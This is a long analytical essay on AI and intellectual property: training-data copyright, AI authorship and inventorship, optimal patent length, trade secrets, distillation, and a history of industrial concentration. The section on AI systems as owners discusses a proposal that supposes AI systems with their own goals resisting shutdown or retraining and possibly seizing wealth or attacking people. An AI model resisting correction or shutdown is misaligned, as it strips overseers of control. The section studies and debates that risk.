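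News sites report such losses. In *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, Kitson (2026) writes that their traffic has dwindled as AI summaries replace ordinary search results, but gives no figures. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google result pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of the gap may exist because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can satisfy.

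The best evidence on output comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Payment might not have prevented this. Stack Overflow has since licensed its archive to Google and OpenAI, but volunteers wrote the answers, and a fee to the site gives them no new reason to write.

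### An adjustment of copyright so far

AI has not yet led to a new set of property rules. American judges are applying fair use, a doctrine that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act in 1976. The Japanese and European copyright exceptions date from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs is new, but owners already had the right to opt out. The money is also small relative to the industry's revenue. The largest known copyright recovery equals less than six days of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales at the July 2026 rate.

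Courts and advisers have mostly accepted training on lawfully obtained works, while objecting to piracy, memorised texts and products that replace the original. If these limits hold, AI companies would get most of what they wanted from training data, and publishers would be left to seek payment mainly for answers that draw on their latest work. The limits could still change, because American appeals courts have barely begun to consider generative AI and the EU judges have yet to rule.

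The dispute over AI training is still at an early stage. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the player-piano dispute took 14 years to settle. A compulsory licence or a levy on training would be a much deeper change than any ruling so far, because it would replace an owner's power to refuse with a right to payment.

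## Who owns what AI produces, and whether patents would still be needed

In deciding who owns what AI produces, nearly every country starts from the rule that an author or inventor must be human. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has challenged this rule more persistently than anyone else and has lost almost everywhere.

### Human authors

Thaler built an AI system, the Creativity Machine, that generated a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He asked the US Copyright Office to register the picture with the machine as its author, and sued when the office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the law requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes, but it ties the length of copyright to the author's life and provides for heirs, which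 makes little sense for a machine. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still consider the question in a later case.

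Most people who use AI want the copyright for themselves, not for the machine. Under the Copyright Office's January 2025 guidance, they can hold copyright only in the expression that a person determined. Prompts alone don't qualify with current tools, because one prompt can produce many different pictures and the user doesn't control which. The office protected the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not the individual AI-generated images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, but the office refused to register it because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim.

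Some countries grant copyright more readily. A British act of 1988 gives 50 years of copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it, although the government has consulted on removing this provision. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture because the user had made creative choices through prompts and settings.

AI companies cannot use a contract to give users a copyright that does not exist. Anthropic's terms assign to users its rights in Claude's outputs, "if any", as Terms.Law (2023) points out. Without copyright, the user cannot stop a stranger from copying the text. COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs* argues that legislators should not change this.

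### Human inventors

Thaler made the same argument about inventions. In patent applications around the world, he named another of his systems, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents, ruled against him in 2022 because the patent statute calls an inventor an "individual". Britain's Supreme Court rejected his applications in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office did not examine whether inventions deserved one. Germany's highest civil court compromised in 2024 by letting Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS. According to Singh, Sareen and Joshi's *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, India follows the American and European rule.

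The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued its current instructions to examiners on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025, replacing those from February 2024. The earlier instructions used a test for joint inventors, which requires each person to have contributed significantly. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) drops this test for a person working alone with AI, because an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. It treats AI like laboratory equipment and requires only that the human conceived the invention, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Rich and Borella (2025) explain that the law itself did not change, but that a new director wants examiners to interpret it more flexibly and grant more patents.

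### Inventions with little human input

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the system names one that works. Under USPTO guidance, a general goal or research plan is not conception, so the chemist may not count as the inventor, and the AI system cannot be an inventor. On a strict reading, the molecule has no inventor and nobody can patent it.

An examiner will rarely discover that no human made an invention, because the USPTO presumes that applicants have named the true inventors. The problem is more likely to come up years later, when the patent owner sues a rival and the rival raises it as a defense. The law firm Nixon Peabody expects defendants to use this argument often, yam News (2026) reports. The firm also warns that the guidance does not bind judges, who have yet to rule on it. A specific prompt helps the owner's case. Giving the system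 genetic data from certain cancer patients and asking for genes that meet stated conditions is much better evidence of conception than asking it to find any possible treatment.

A patent usually contains several claims, each defining something the owner can stop others from doing. Nixon Peabody reads a recent ruling, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, as suggesting that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent. If each of ten claims independently had a 5% chance of lacking a human inventor, the chance that at least one claim lacked one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) advises investors to price this uncertainty as a separate risk.

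*Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) proposes using test cases to settle how much human input a patent should require. Applicants would apply for patents on inventions with different levels of human involvement and describe exactly what the people and the AI had contributed. Patent offices would then have to rule on each one. The idea is sensible, but appeals could take years, and by then people might be using AI differently.

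### Obviousness when every expert has AI

Even a human inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. If ordinary engineers can use an AI system to solve a problem in an afternoon, many more inventions become obvious. The law professor Ryan Abbott argued in 2019 that inventive machines could eventually make nearly everything obvious.

A court could test whether an invention is obvious by giving the problem to an AI system, but the result would be hard to interpret. The system must know nothing published after the filing date, and the wording of the problem must not give away the answer. If the system finds the invention in one run out of a hundred, the judge still has to decide whether that makes it obvious. Access also matters, because a company whose private model is far better than anything it sells could patent inventions that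 are easy for its own staff but difficult for everyone else.

A stricter obviousness test has a better economic basis than the rule about human inventors. Under American law, it does not matter how an inventor arrived at an invention, so an accidental discovery can earn the same patent as ten years of work. But the Supreme Court explained in 1966 that the obviousness test should identify inventions that would not have appeared without the incentive of a patent. The human-inventor rule, by contrast, can deny a patent to an expensive AI-led project that needed one and allow it for a cheap idea that a person happened to have.

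### How long protection must last

The incentive argument for patents can be written as a formula. An inventor who earns a steady profit while the patent lasts, and nothing afterwards, recovers the cost of invention if

profit × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r* ≥ cost

where *T* is the length of protection in years and *r* is the interest rate. The left-hand side is the present value of the profits: money that arrives later counts for less. Solving for the shortest sufficient term gives

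*T* = −ln(1 − *r* × cost / profit) / *r*

With a profit of 10 a year, interest of 5% and a cost of 100, *T* is about 14 years. If AI cuts the cost to 10, *T* falls to about one year. A 20-year patent is worth about 126 at the start in both cases, so at the lower cost it would pay the inventor more than twelve times what the invention cost. Customers would pay the difference through higher prices, and some would go without.

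*Market Dynamics, Governance and Open Research Metadata in the AI Era* (2026) describes William Nordhaus's 1969 model, which set the best patent length by weighing the incentive to invent against the loss from monopoly pricing. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, de Rassenfosse (2026) argues that the debate about machine inventors misses this economic trade-off. If AI makes candidate inventions cheap to produce, patents may become windfalls for ideas that would have appeared anyway.

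Governments could not easily act on this conclusion. World Trade Organization rules require members to offer patent protection for at least 20 years from filing in every field of technology, so shortening all patents would mean agreeing a new treaty or breaking the current one. A country could more easily raise the renewal fees that owners pay to keep a patent in force, so that they let less valuable patents lapse early.

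### Costs that AI does not remove

The one-year figure assumes that AI cuts the entire cost of bringing an invention to market and leaves the profit unchanged. The calculation changes considerably without those assumptions:

| Case | Cost | Profit per year | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 13.9 years |
| AI makes everything cheap | 10 | 10 | 1.0 years |
| AI makes the idea cheap, but trials still cost 70 | 73 | 10 | 9.1 years |
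| AI makes everything cheap, but similar products reduce profit | 10 | 2 | 5.8 years |

The case with expensive trials resembles a new drug, and the firm needs even more than nine years. Firms usually file the patent before clinical trials. If the trials take ten of the patent's 20 years, the remaining ten years of profits are worth only about 48 at the start, while the idea and the trials would cost about 58, even with the trial spending spread evenly over the ten years. De Rassenfosse accordingly treats drugs and biotechnology as fields where the law would have to preserve incentives. The same holds for a new material or battery that requires an expensive factory, if rivals can enter without repeating the first firm's mistakes.

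The best evidence comes from research into new uses for drugs already on the market. A company can patent a new use, but once cheap generic copies are on sale, pharmacists can supply them for any purpose, so the patent is nearly impossible to enforce. In *Missing Markets for Innovation*, Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025) found that investment in this research almost stopped once generics were on sale, and they value the missing research in the trillions of dollars. The drug already exists in these cases, so the expensive part is proving that it works for another disease, and companies would still have to pay for that even if AI made it easier to come up with ideas for new uses.

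Drug companies may not need patents in particular. Syed (2025), in *Does Pharma Need Patents?*, reports a scholarly consensus that they do, but a government can also protect a drug by refusing to approve copies for some years. The United States already does this for five years for most new chemical drugs and 12 years for biological ones. This protection starts when regulators approve the drug, so slow trials don't use it up. It would let a government shorten other patents without removing the reward for testing medicines.

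Changing the term of each patent might also have less effect than the formula suggests. Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, describe how brand-name companies patent their drugs and generic companies challenge those patents in court. The number of patents per drug has risen sharply, but the average time without generic competition has changed little. AI could make patents and legal challenges cheaper to write, which could lead companies to file more of them and spend more overall.

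### Faster copying and duplicated research

An inventor also has a head start while rivals learn to copy the product. If copying takes three years, an invention that needs only one year of protection can do without a patent. AI that could take apart a competitor's software or redesign its machine within a month would remove most of that head start. Cheaper invention therefore reduces the need for patents only if copying does not speed up too much too.

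Races between inventors are a reason for shorter patents. Suppose any firm can look for an invention at a cost of 10, every entrant has an equal chance of being first, and the winner gets the 20-year patent worth 126. Entering is then profitable for up to 12 firms, which together would spend 120 on something one firm could have found for 10. A two-year patent, worth about 19, would attract only one firm. The waste is smaller if the firms try different methods or if the race brings an important invention forward by years.

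*Protecting Intermediate Innovations When Ideas Are Scarce* (2026) models how a firm that patents an early discovery may attract rivals into a race for the final product, causing wasteful duplication. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, another theoretical model, more research firms enter when AI becomes cheaper relative to other inputs, but each combines ideas that are closer together. Nobody has yet measured how much duplicated research AI causes.

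### Whether firms would give up protection

Döttling, Emery and Zhao (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output*, model a firm that chooses between human researchers and AI. The government wants to protect only work with enough human input, but it can observe that input only imperfectly.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the rule affects a firm's choice. Human researchers cost 60 and produce a protected invention worth 100, for a gain of 40. AI costs 20 and produces an unprotected invention worth 50, for a gain of 30. The firm hires people, so the rule has stopped it from using a much cheaper method. If AI's cost falls to 5, the gain from using it rises to 45, and the firm switches to AI and gives up protection. Döttling and colleagues describe the first outcome as the intellectual property system "killing" AI use and the second as cheap AI "killing"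 the system.

Intellectual property could survive as a subsidy for employing people, if society values human involvement for its own sake. According to Purdue University's *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026), this is more plausible for novels and music than for patentable inventions, since consumers tend to prefer art made by people. Patients, by contrast, care mostly about whether a vaccine works. Copyright could also certify that a person had written a book.

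Firms have not given up on patents so far. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that patent offices granted more AI patents in the latest year than ever before. But most of these patents cover AI technology, not things that AI invented. Because patents take years to obtain, the count also mainly reflects earlier decisions to apply.

### Mathematics without patents

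In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI released the proof and a computer-checkable version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November it published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). This means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps. OpenAI had released the faster method in October, and outside researchers soon produced their own proof of it.

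These theorems could not be patented, because the law treats mathematical truths as abstract ideas that nobody can own. OpenAI still paid for the work and gave the results away. It sells access to its models, so a famous proof serves as an advertisement for them. Cornish engineers similarly shared their designs and earned their living from the next job.

The example is good evidence that AI companies will pay for some discoveries without exclusive rights, but it doesn't show much about what would happen if patents disappeared in other fields. Mathematicians have always worked without patents on their theorems. A proof also needs no clinical trial or factory, and a computer can check it without much computation. Turning the result into a product would be different. A method that takes fewer steps for enormous tables may be slower at ordinary sizes, and an engineer who built a chip around it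 might still seek a patent on the chip.

### Trade secrets and model weights

Secrecy suits AI-generated inventions because trade secret protection does not depend on who invented something. The owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information confidential. Nixon Peabody recommends considering trade secret protection when an invention has no clear human inventor, and warns that typing the details into a public AI tool could end that protection.

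AI may also make secrets shorter-lived. If a rival has a 50% chance of discovering a process each year, secrecy lasts two years on average, far less than a patent. But that would still be long enough for an invention that can recover its cost in one year. Cheaper invention could therefore push firms towards secrecy even as secrets became harder to keep, and the public would lose the descriptions published in patents. American law lets inventors choose between patents and secrecy, as KJK explains, because the Supreme Court held in *Kewanee Oil* that patent law does not displace trade secret law.

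An AI company's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights. Copyright covers the training code that people wrote, but it is doubtful that it covers the weights, because an automated process sets them. A company could patent a new training method only if the method was more than an abstract idea, and it would have to publish the method. Most developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use them remotely. Trade secret law forbids an employee or hacker to take the weights, but it doesn't stop a rival from independently training an equally good model.

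Engineers can take knowledge to a new employer even if they leave every file behind. Companies now use trade secret lawsuits against competitors and former staff, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through people it had hired. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). In July Apple sued OpenAI over its plans for consumer hardware. By October OpenAI had accused a former employee of taking files about an unreleased product to Apple (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

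In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj doubt that patents or secrecy will keep new AI developers out for long. They expect that control over computing capacity, private data and other necessary assets will matter more.

### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights. In distillation, developers send questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the useful answers and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. This copies the teacher's behaviour on the chosen tasks, but the student usually does not match the teacher's full abilities. The method is common and often uncontroversial, since AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

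A few thousand answers from one AI model can help improve another. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Anthropic alleged much larger campaigns in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which gives a student model more to learn from than the answer alone. When Anthropic released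 a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The evidence about the accounts and traffic comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping these competitors.

Copyright does little to help AI companies stop competitors from training on their models' answers, because most answers have no human author and so copyright doesn't protect them. Contracts are more useful, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use them to restrict customers from training competing models on outputs. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a developer that buys answers from someone else may never have agreed. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds that when questions arrive through scattered accounts and intermediaries, the company must still prove who sent them and how much harm they did.

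Under trade secret law, whether distillation is legal depends largely on how the developer got access to the model. American law allows reverse engineering, which means buying a product and studying it to learn how it works. A developer that pays for access and records the answers has done something similar. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing view, that distillation extracts the learned patterns on which the AI company spent billions of dollars. The federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a developer's use of fake accounts strengthens the AI company's case. The company would still have to show that answers it sells to millions of people reveal a trade secret. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, told the *New York Times* in June 2026 that it was not clear whether distillation was illegal,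 according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices* reports that AI companies have not brought patent claims over distillation.

AI companies are in an awkward position because they defend training on other people's books as fair use while forbidding competitors to train on their models' answers. Unlike authors, who own copyright in their books, the companies mostly own nothing in the answers. But a developer who opens an account with OpenAI or Anthropic has agreed to a contract about how the answers can be used, while a reader who buys a novel has usually signed no contract about its use.

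Technical barriers have done more than lawsuits so far against distillation. Anthropic has built software to detect suspicious patterns of questions, tightened its checks on new accounts and shared information with other AI companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says such safeguards partly explain why the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November release date for a new model. Similarly, barbed wire helped farmers on the American plains more than a law making cattle owners pay for damage. The US government is now adding its own measures against distillation.

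### AI systems as owners

A far deeper change would be to let AI systems own property themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems this right, along with the rights to make contracts and sue for harm done to them. Their main reason is human safety, and the proposal does not depend on whether such systems are conscious.

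Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems pursue their own goals, which differ from people's. People may want to switch off or retrain such a system, which gives it a reason to resist. Suppose each side gets 10 if neither attacks, 12 if only it attacks, 0 if only the other attacks, and 2 if both attack. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 2. If peaceful trade adds 5 for each side, each gets 15 when neither attacks, and neither gains by attacking first. Property and contracts make that trade possible, because an AI system has little reason to work for payment it cannot keep. But each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade does not guarantee peace.

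Trade might also stop protecting people once AI systems no longer needed anything from them. An AI system strong enough to ignore the courts could take what it wanted, and people would have given it money and legal standing by then. If AI systems started with 1% of all wealth and their holdings grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of it after about 30 years. A government could tax or cap these holdings, but that would weaken the incentive that Salib and Goldstein want to create.

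A company can run a million copies of one model, so the law would have to decide whether the copies were one owner or a million, and what happened to their property when the company replaced the model. Companies might also assign their debts to an AI system with no money, leaving the people it harmed unable to collect. If developers succeed in building AI systems that pursue only their users' aims, the conflict the proposal is meant to solve would not arise.

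American law lets software agree to a contract, but the contract binds the person or company using the software. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. An algorithm may still be able to control property indirectly. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American states' company laws would let people set up a firm, put an algorithm in charge through its operating agreement, and then withdraw. The firm would own the property, and the algorithm would decide what to do with it.

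## What earlier technologies did to competition

How much an owner gains from a technology depends partly on how many rivals also have it. Cotton spinning, the leading industry of the early Industrial Revolution, had many competitors. In 1811 the inventor Samuel Crompton surveyed the mills within 60 miles of Bolton in Lancashire and counted about 650. If they had all been the same size and separately owned, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration would have been about 15, compared with 10,000 for a monopoly. A few Manchester firms employed more than 1,000 people, but most mills were small.

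Railways and many industries of the Second Industrial Revolution became more concentrated. By the early twentieth century, a few firms dominated American oil refining, steel and meatpacking, and the same was true of car-making within a generation.

### Why some industries became concentrated

A cotton spinner could start small. Crompton had not patented the spinning mule, machine makers sold it to anyone, and some mill owners rented out rooms with steam power included. Beyond a modest size, a larger mill was not much cheaper to run per pound of yarn.

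Steelworks and refineries had much larger fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm produces:

cost per unit = fixed cost ÷ output + extra cost of each unit

Suppose a plant costs $1 million a year to own and $2 for each unit it makes. Each unit costs $12 if the plant makes 100,000 a year, but only $3 if it makes a million. The historian Alfred Chandler stressed that such a plant had low unit costs only if its managers kept enough material flowing through it, as Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) explain in a working-paper version of *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*.

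Railways also had unusually high sunk costs, because nobody can sell a tunnel for use elsewhere. The owner of an existing line would keep running trains at any fare that covered coal and wages, so a company that built a second line between the same towns might never recover its investment. Railways had a further reason to merge, because joining their networks connected more pairs of towns. Two separate railways that each link 10 towns offer journeys between 45 pairs each, or 90 in total. A single railway linking all 20 towns offers 190.

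In meatpacking, the obstacle for new firms was distribution. Until the 1870s, railways carried live cattle from the Great Plains to eastern cities, where local butchers slaughtered them. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019) describes how Gustavus Swift replaced this trade by slaughtering cattle in the Midwest and shipping only the beef. Swift and an engineer designed a refrigerated railway car, but railways that had invested in cattle cars refused to carry it. He turned to the Grand Trunk railway, which had little invested in shipping live cattle, bought rights to harvest ice on the Great Lakes and built ice stations along the route. Where wholesalers would not cooperate, he sometimes sold beef straight from the railway cars at very low prices.

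A competitor therefore needed a whole delivery system as well as a slaughterhouse. By 1887 Swift and three firms with similar systems supplied about 85% of the dressed beef sold across state lines. The same innovations ruined many small butchers but made fresh beef cheaper and easier for consumers to get.

### The merger wave of 1895 to 1904

Swift's firm grew large through innovation, but many other American giants began as mergers of competitors. Lamoreaux's *Introduction* (1985) counts four such consolidations in 1895, 63 in 1899 and three in 1904. In total, about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations. Creanza's *Factories of Ideas?* (2025) counts more than 2,600 firms, but its data include some mergers between firms that were not direct competitors. At first, about a third of Lamoreaux's combinations held more than 70% of their markets, and half held more than 40%.

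Lamoreaux attributes the merger wave to price wars during the depression that began in 1893. Suppose two nail makers each owe $50,000 a year on their plants and spend $1 a keg on wire and wages. At 100,000 kegs a year, a keg costs each of them $1.50. If the price falls to $1.20, each loses $30,000 by staying open but $50,000 by closing, so both stay open. Each also has a reason to undercut the other, since any extra keg that sells for more than $1 reduces its loss.

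Not every industry with high fixed costs had such a price war. *Quantitative and qualitative evidence on the great merger movement* (Lamoreaux, 1985) argues that the most vulnerable industries were those that had expanded quickly just before the depression. Their firms were new and closely matched, with high fixed costs, few loyal customers and little idea of how rivals would respond to a price cut. This explains why wire-nail makers merged and steel-rail makers did not. Manufacturers tried to agree on prices, but the agreements kept breaking down. When share prices recovered at the end of the decade, the manufacturers merged instead.

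Bittlingmayer's *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* offers a legal explanation. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlawed agreements in restraint of trade, and from 1895 the courts interpreted it as forbidding cartels while allowing mergers. In 1898 a federal appeals court ruled against six makers of cast-iron pipe that had rigged their bids. By the time the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1899, the six had merged. The law probably pushed firms from price-fixing towards merger. But it applied to every industry, so it cannot explain why firms merged in some industries and not in others, which Lamoreaux's account explains better.

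Most of the combinations soon lost their dominance. When they raised prices, new firms entered, and Lamoreaux's *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* finds that most combinations were less efficient than these rivals. In a 1935 study of the 1901–1932 earnings of 136 of the more powerful mergers, Shaw Livermore judged 44% of them successes and 37% complete failures. These figures measure profit, not market share, and a firm could stay profitable after losing its dominance.

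The exceptions had some way of keeping competitors out. U.S. Steel's share of American steel production fell from about two-thirds in 1901, its first year, to about half by 1911. It still led the industry for decades because it controlled so much of the iron ore, according to Lamoreaux's *The Great Merger Movement*.

### The Sherman Act and Standard Oil

Standard Oil had earlier come to dominate American oil refining without being much more efficient than its competitors. Its share of the market rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s. In 1872 several railways planned to give selected refiners discounts on their own shipments and a payment for each barrel their competitors shipped. Before opposition from oil producers stopped the plan, John D. Rockefeller used the threat of it to buy out most of Standard's rivals in Cleveland. Standard was then large enough to demand discounts from the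 railways on its own.

Critics of Standard Oil objected mainly to its treatment of competitors and its political influence, rather than to high prices. The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents in the 1870s, mostly because the oil fields were producing more. Ohio's attorney general sued to dissolve the company and won in 1892, despite threats from a Republican party boss. Standard dissolved the trust that held its companies together but kept its monopoly by reorganising under New Jersey law, which let one corporation own shares in others.

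The federal government succeeded in breaking up Standard Oil in 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies. By then Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 64%, as new oil fields brought in new competitors. Shareholders received stock in each successor company, so the same people still owned the industry's largest firms.

The court also limited the Sherman Act. Under its "rule of reason", price-fixing agreements were illegal in themselves, but a large merged company broke the law only if it had set out to exclude others from the trade. A firm could therefore hold most of a market lawfully. The government's cases against U.S. Steel and the farm-machinery maker International Harvester lasted into the 1920s and failed. In 1912 a jury acquitted the leading meatpackers, who had jointly owned a company that adjusted its output to steady prices.

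Congress responded in 1914 with the Clayton Act, which banned mergers that would substantially reduce competition. Congress also created the Federal Trade Commission to police unfair methods of competition. Lamoreaux credits these laws with stopping firms from buying up all their competitors as Standard had done. The law now limited what owners could do with property they had lawfully bought, which was a deep change in the rules. Many firms still came to dominate their markets by growing, which the law allowed.

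### How new industries lose most of their firms

Car-making became concentrated without an industry-wide merger. Klepper's (2001) *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* traces every American company that made cars for sale between 1895 and 1966. Entry peaked at 82 firms in 1907. The total number of firms reached 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941, although far more people were buying cars. Only 15 firms entered after 1922. Ford and General Motors made 38% of the industry's cars in 1911 and more than 60% in the 1920s. After 1930, they and Chrysler made over 80%.

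Klepper explains this "shakeout" by the returns to research, which includes any effort to improve a car or the way a firm makes it:

gain from research = saving per car × number of cars − cost of research

If an improvement costs $100,000 to develop, saves $10 a car and has to pay for itself within a year, it loses money for a firm that makes 5,000 cars a year but earns $900,000 for one that makes 100,000. Larger firms therefore do more research, which lowers their costs and lets them grow further. If the saving per car rises with the square root of research spending, a firm with twice the output will spend four times as much on research and save twice as much on each car.

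Early entrants have the advantage because they have had longer to grow, and expanding quickly is expensive. As costs and prices fall, new firms stop entering and weaker firms leave. Klepper's model produces this result even though it assumes that every rival can copy an innovation for free after one period. So copying alone may not keep an industry competitive if the leaders keep improving their products and benefit from each improvement first.

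Other economists explain shakeouts by a single event. In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald trace the sharp fall in the number of American tyre makers in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916. Firms that failed to adopt the new technology left the industry. In a third theory, summarised in AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*, James Utterback and Fernando Suárez argue that once makers settle on a standard design, they compete on production methods, which favours large firms.

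These theories differ about which firms survive. Klepper's theory predicts a lasting advantage for early and experienced entrants, which fits the car and television industries well. According to Klepper, the larger and more experienced radio makers were the most likely to start making television sets, and they also lasted longest. American laser makers, however, went more than 30 years without a shakeout, partly because surgeons, factories and laboratories needed different kinds of laser, so an improvement in one kind did little for sales of another.

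### A century of rising concentration

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, studied whether large firms became more important in the American economy as a whole, rather than in individual industries. They used tax statistics from 1918 to 2018, which group corporations by size, to estimate how much the largest ones owned, sold and earned. The top 1% of corporations held 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018.

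The timing differed by sector:

| Share of assets held by the sector's top 1% of corporations | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

The top 1% of US corporations grew from roughly 4,600 firms in 1930 to 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from about 463,000 to 5.8 million. But the share held by a fixed number of firms also rose. The 100 largest manufacturers held about 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than half by the 1970s.

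In their 2022 working paper, Kwon and colleagues linked the rise in concentration to technology. Concentration rose most in industries that shifted investment towards research, computers and software, and it rose at about the time of the shift. These industries also grew faster. Such spending is mostly a fixed cost, so the pattern fits Chandler's argument about scale. They found no significant relationship between concentration and the number of federal antitrust cases. The link with technology is a correlation, though, and large firms may choose to spend more on research and computers.

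Lamoreaux sees no clear trend in concentration during the middle of the twentieth century. This conflicts less with Kwon and colleagues' account than it appears to. In their data, the share of the top 1% in manufacturing rose only from 67% in the 1930s to 70% in the 1950s. The measures also differ. The average share of the four largest firms in narrowly defined manufacturing industries, counting each industry equally, barely changed between 1963 and 1982. Large companies can increase their share of the whole economy by expanding into many industries without dominating any of them.

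National concentration can rise even when local markets become more competitive. Suppose 100 towns each have one grocer, and a national chain opens a shop in every town and takes half the trade. The chain now has 50% of national sales, where no firm had more than 1% before. Yet shoppers in each town can choose between two shops instead of one, and the local Herfindahl–Hirschman index falls from 10,000 to 5,000.

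Profits are more direct evidence of market power than concentration is, and the two did not rise together. Profit as a share of sales collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, declined until the 1980s and then rose slightly. Economists dispute how much firms' markups over cost have risen since 1980, but estimates show no rise before then. For most of the century, concentration rose without any clear sign that large firms were charging customers more relative to their costs.

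### Dominant firms and invention

A dominant firm can also affect customers through what it invents or stops others from inventing. Creanza measured the effect of the merger wave on "breakthroughs", meaning patents that differed from earlier ones and influenced later ones. The study compared technologies in which the merging firms had been active with those in which they had not. Creanza estimates that the wave raised the number of breakthroughs between 1905 and 1940 by 13%. They rose by about 30% in science-based fields such as chemistry and electronics, but fell by nearly 7% elsewhere.

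Merged firms were more likely to open research laboratories, and inventors became more productive when they joined a firm with one. The comparison is more convincing because the two groups of technologies had followed similar trends before the mergers, but it is hard to rule out that chemistry and electronics would have advanced quickly after 1900 anyway.

The Bell System had one of the most successful corporate laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947. It also ran most American telephone lines and made its own equipment. The government sued in 1949, alleging that Bell shut other manufacturers out of the equipment market. The case was settled in 1956 by a court order known as a consent decree. Bell avoided a breakup but had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

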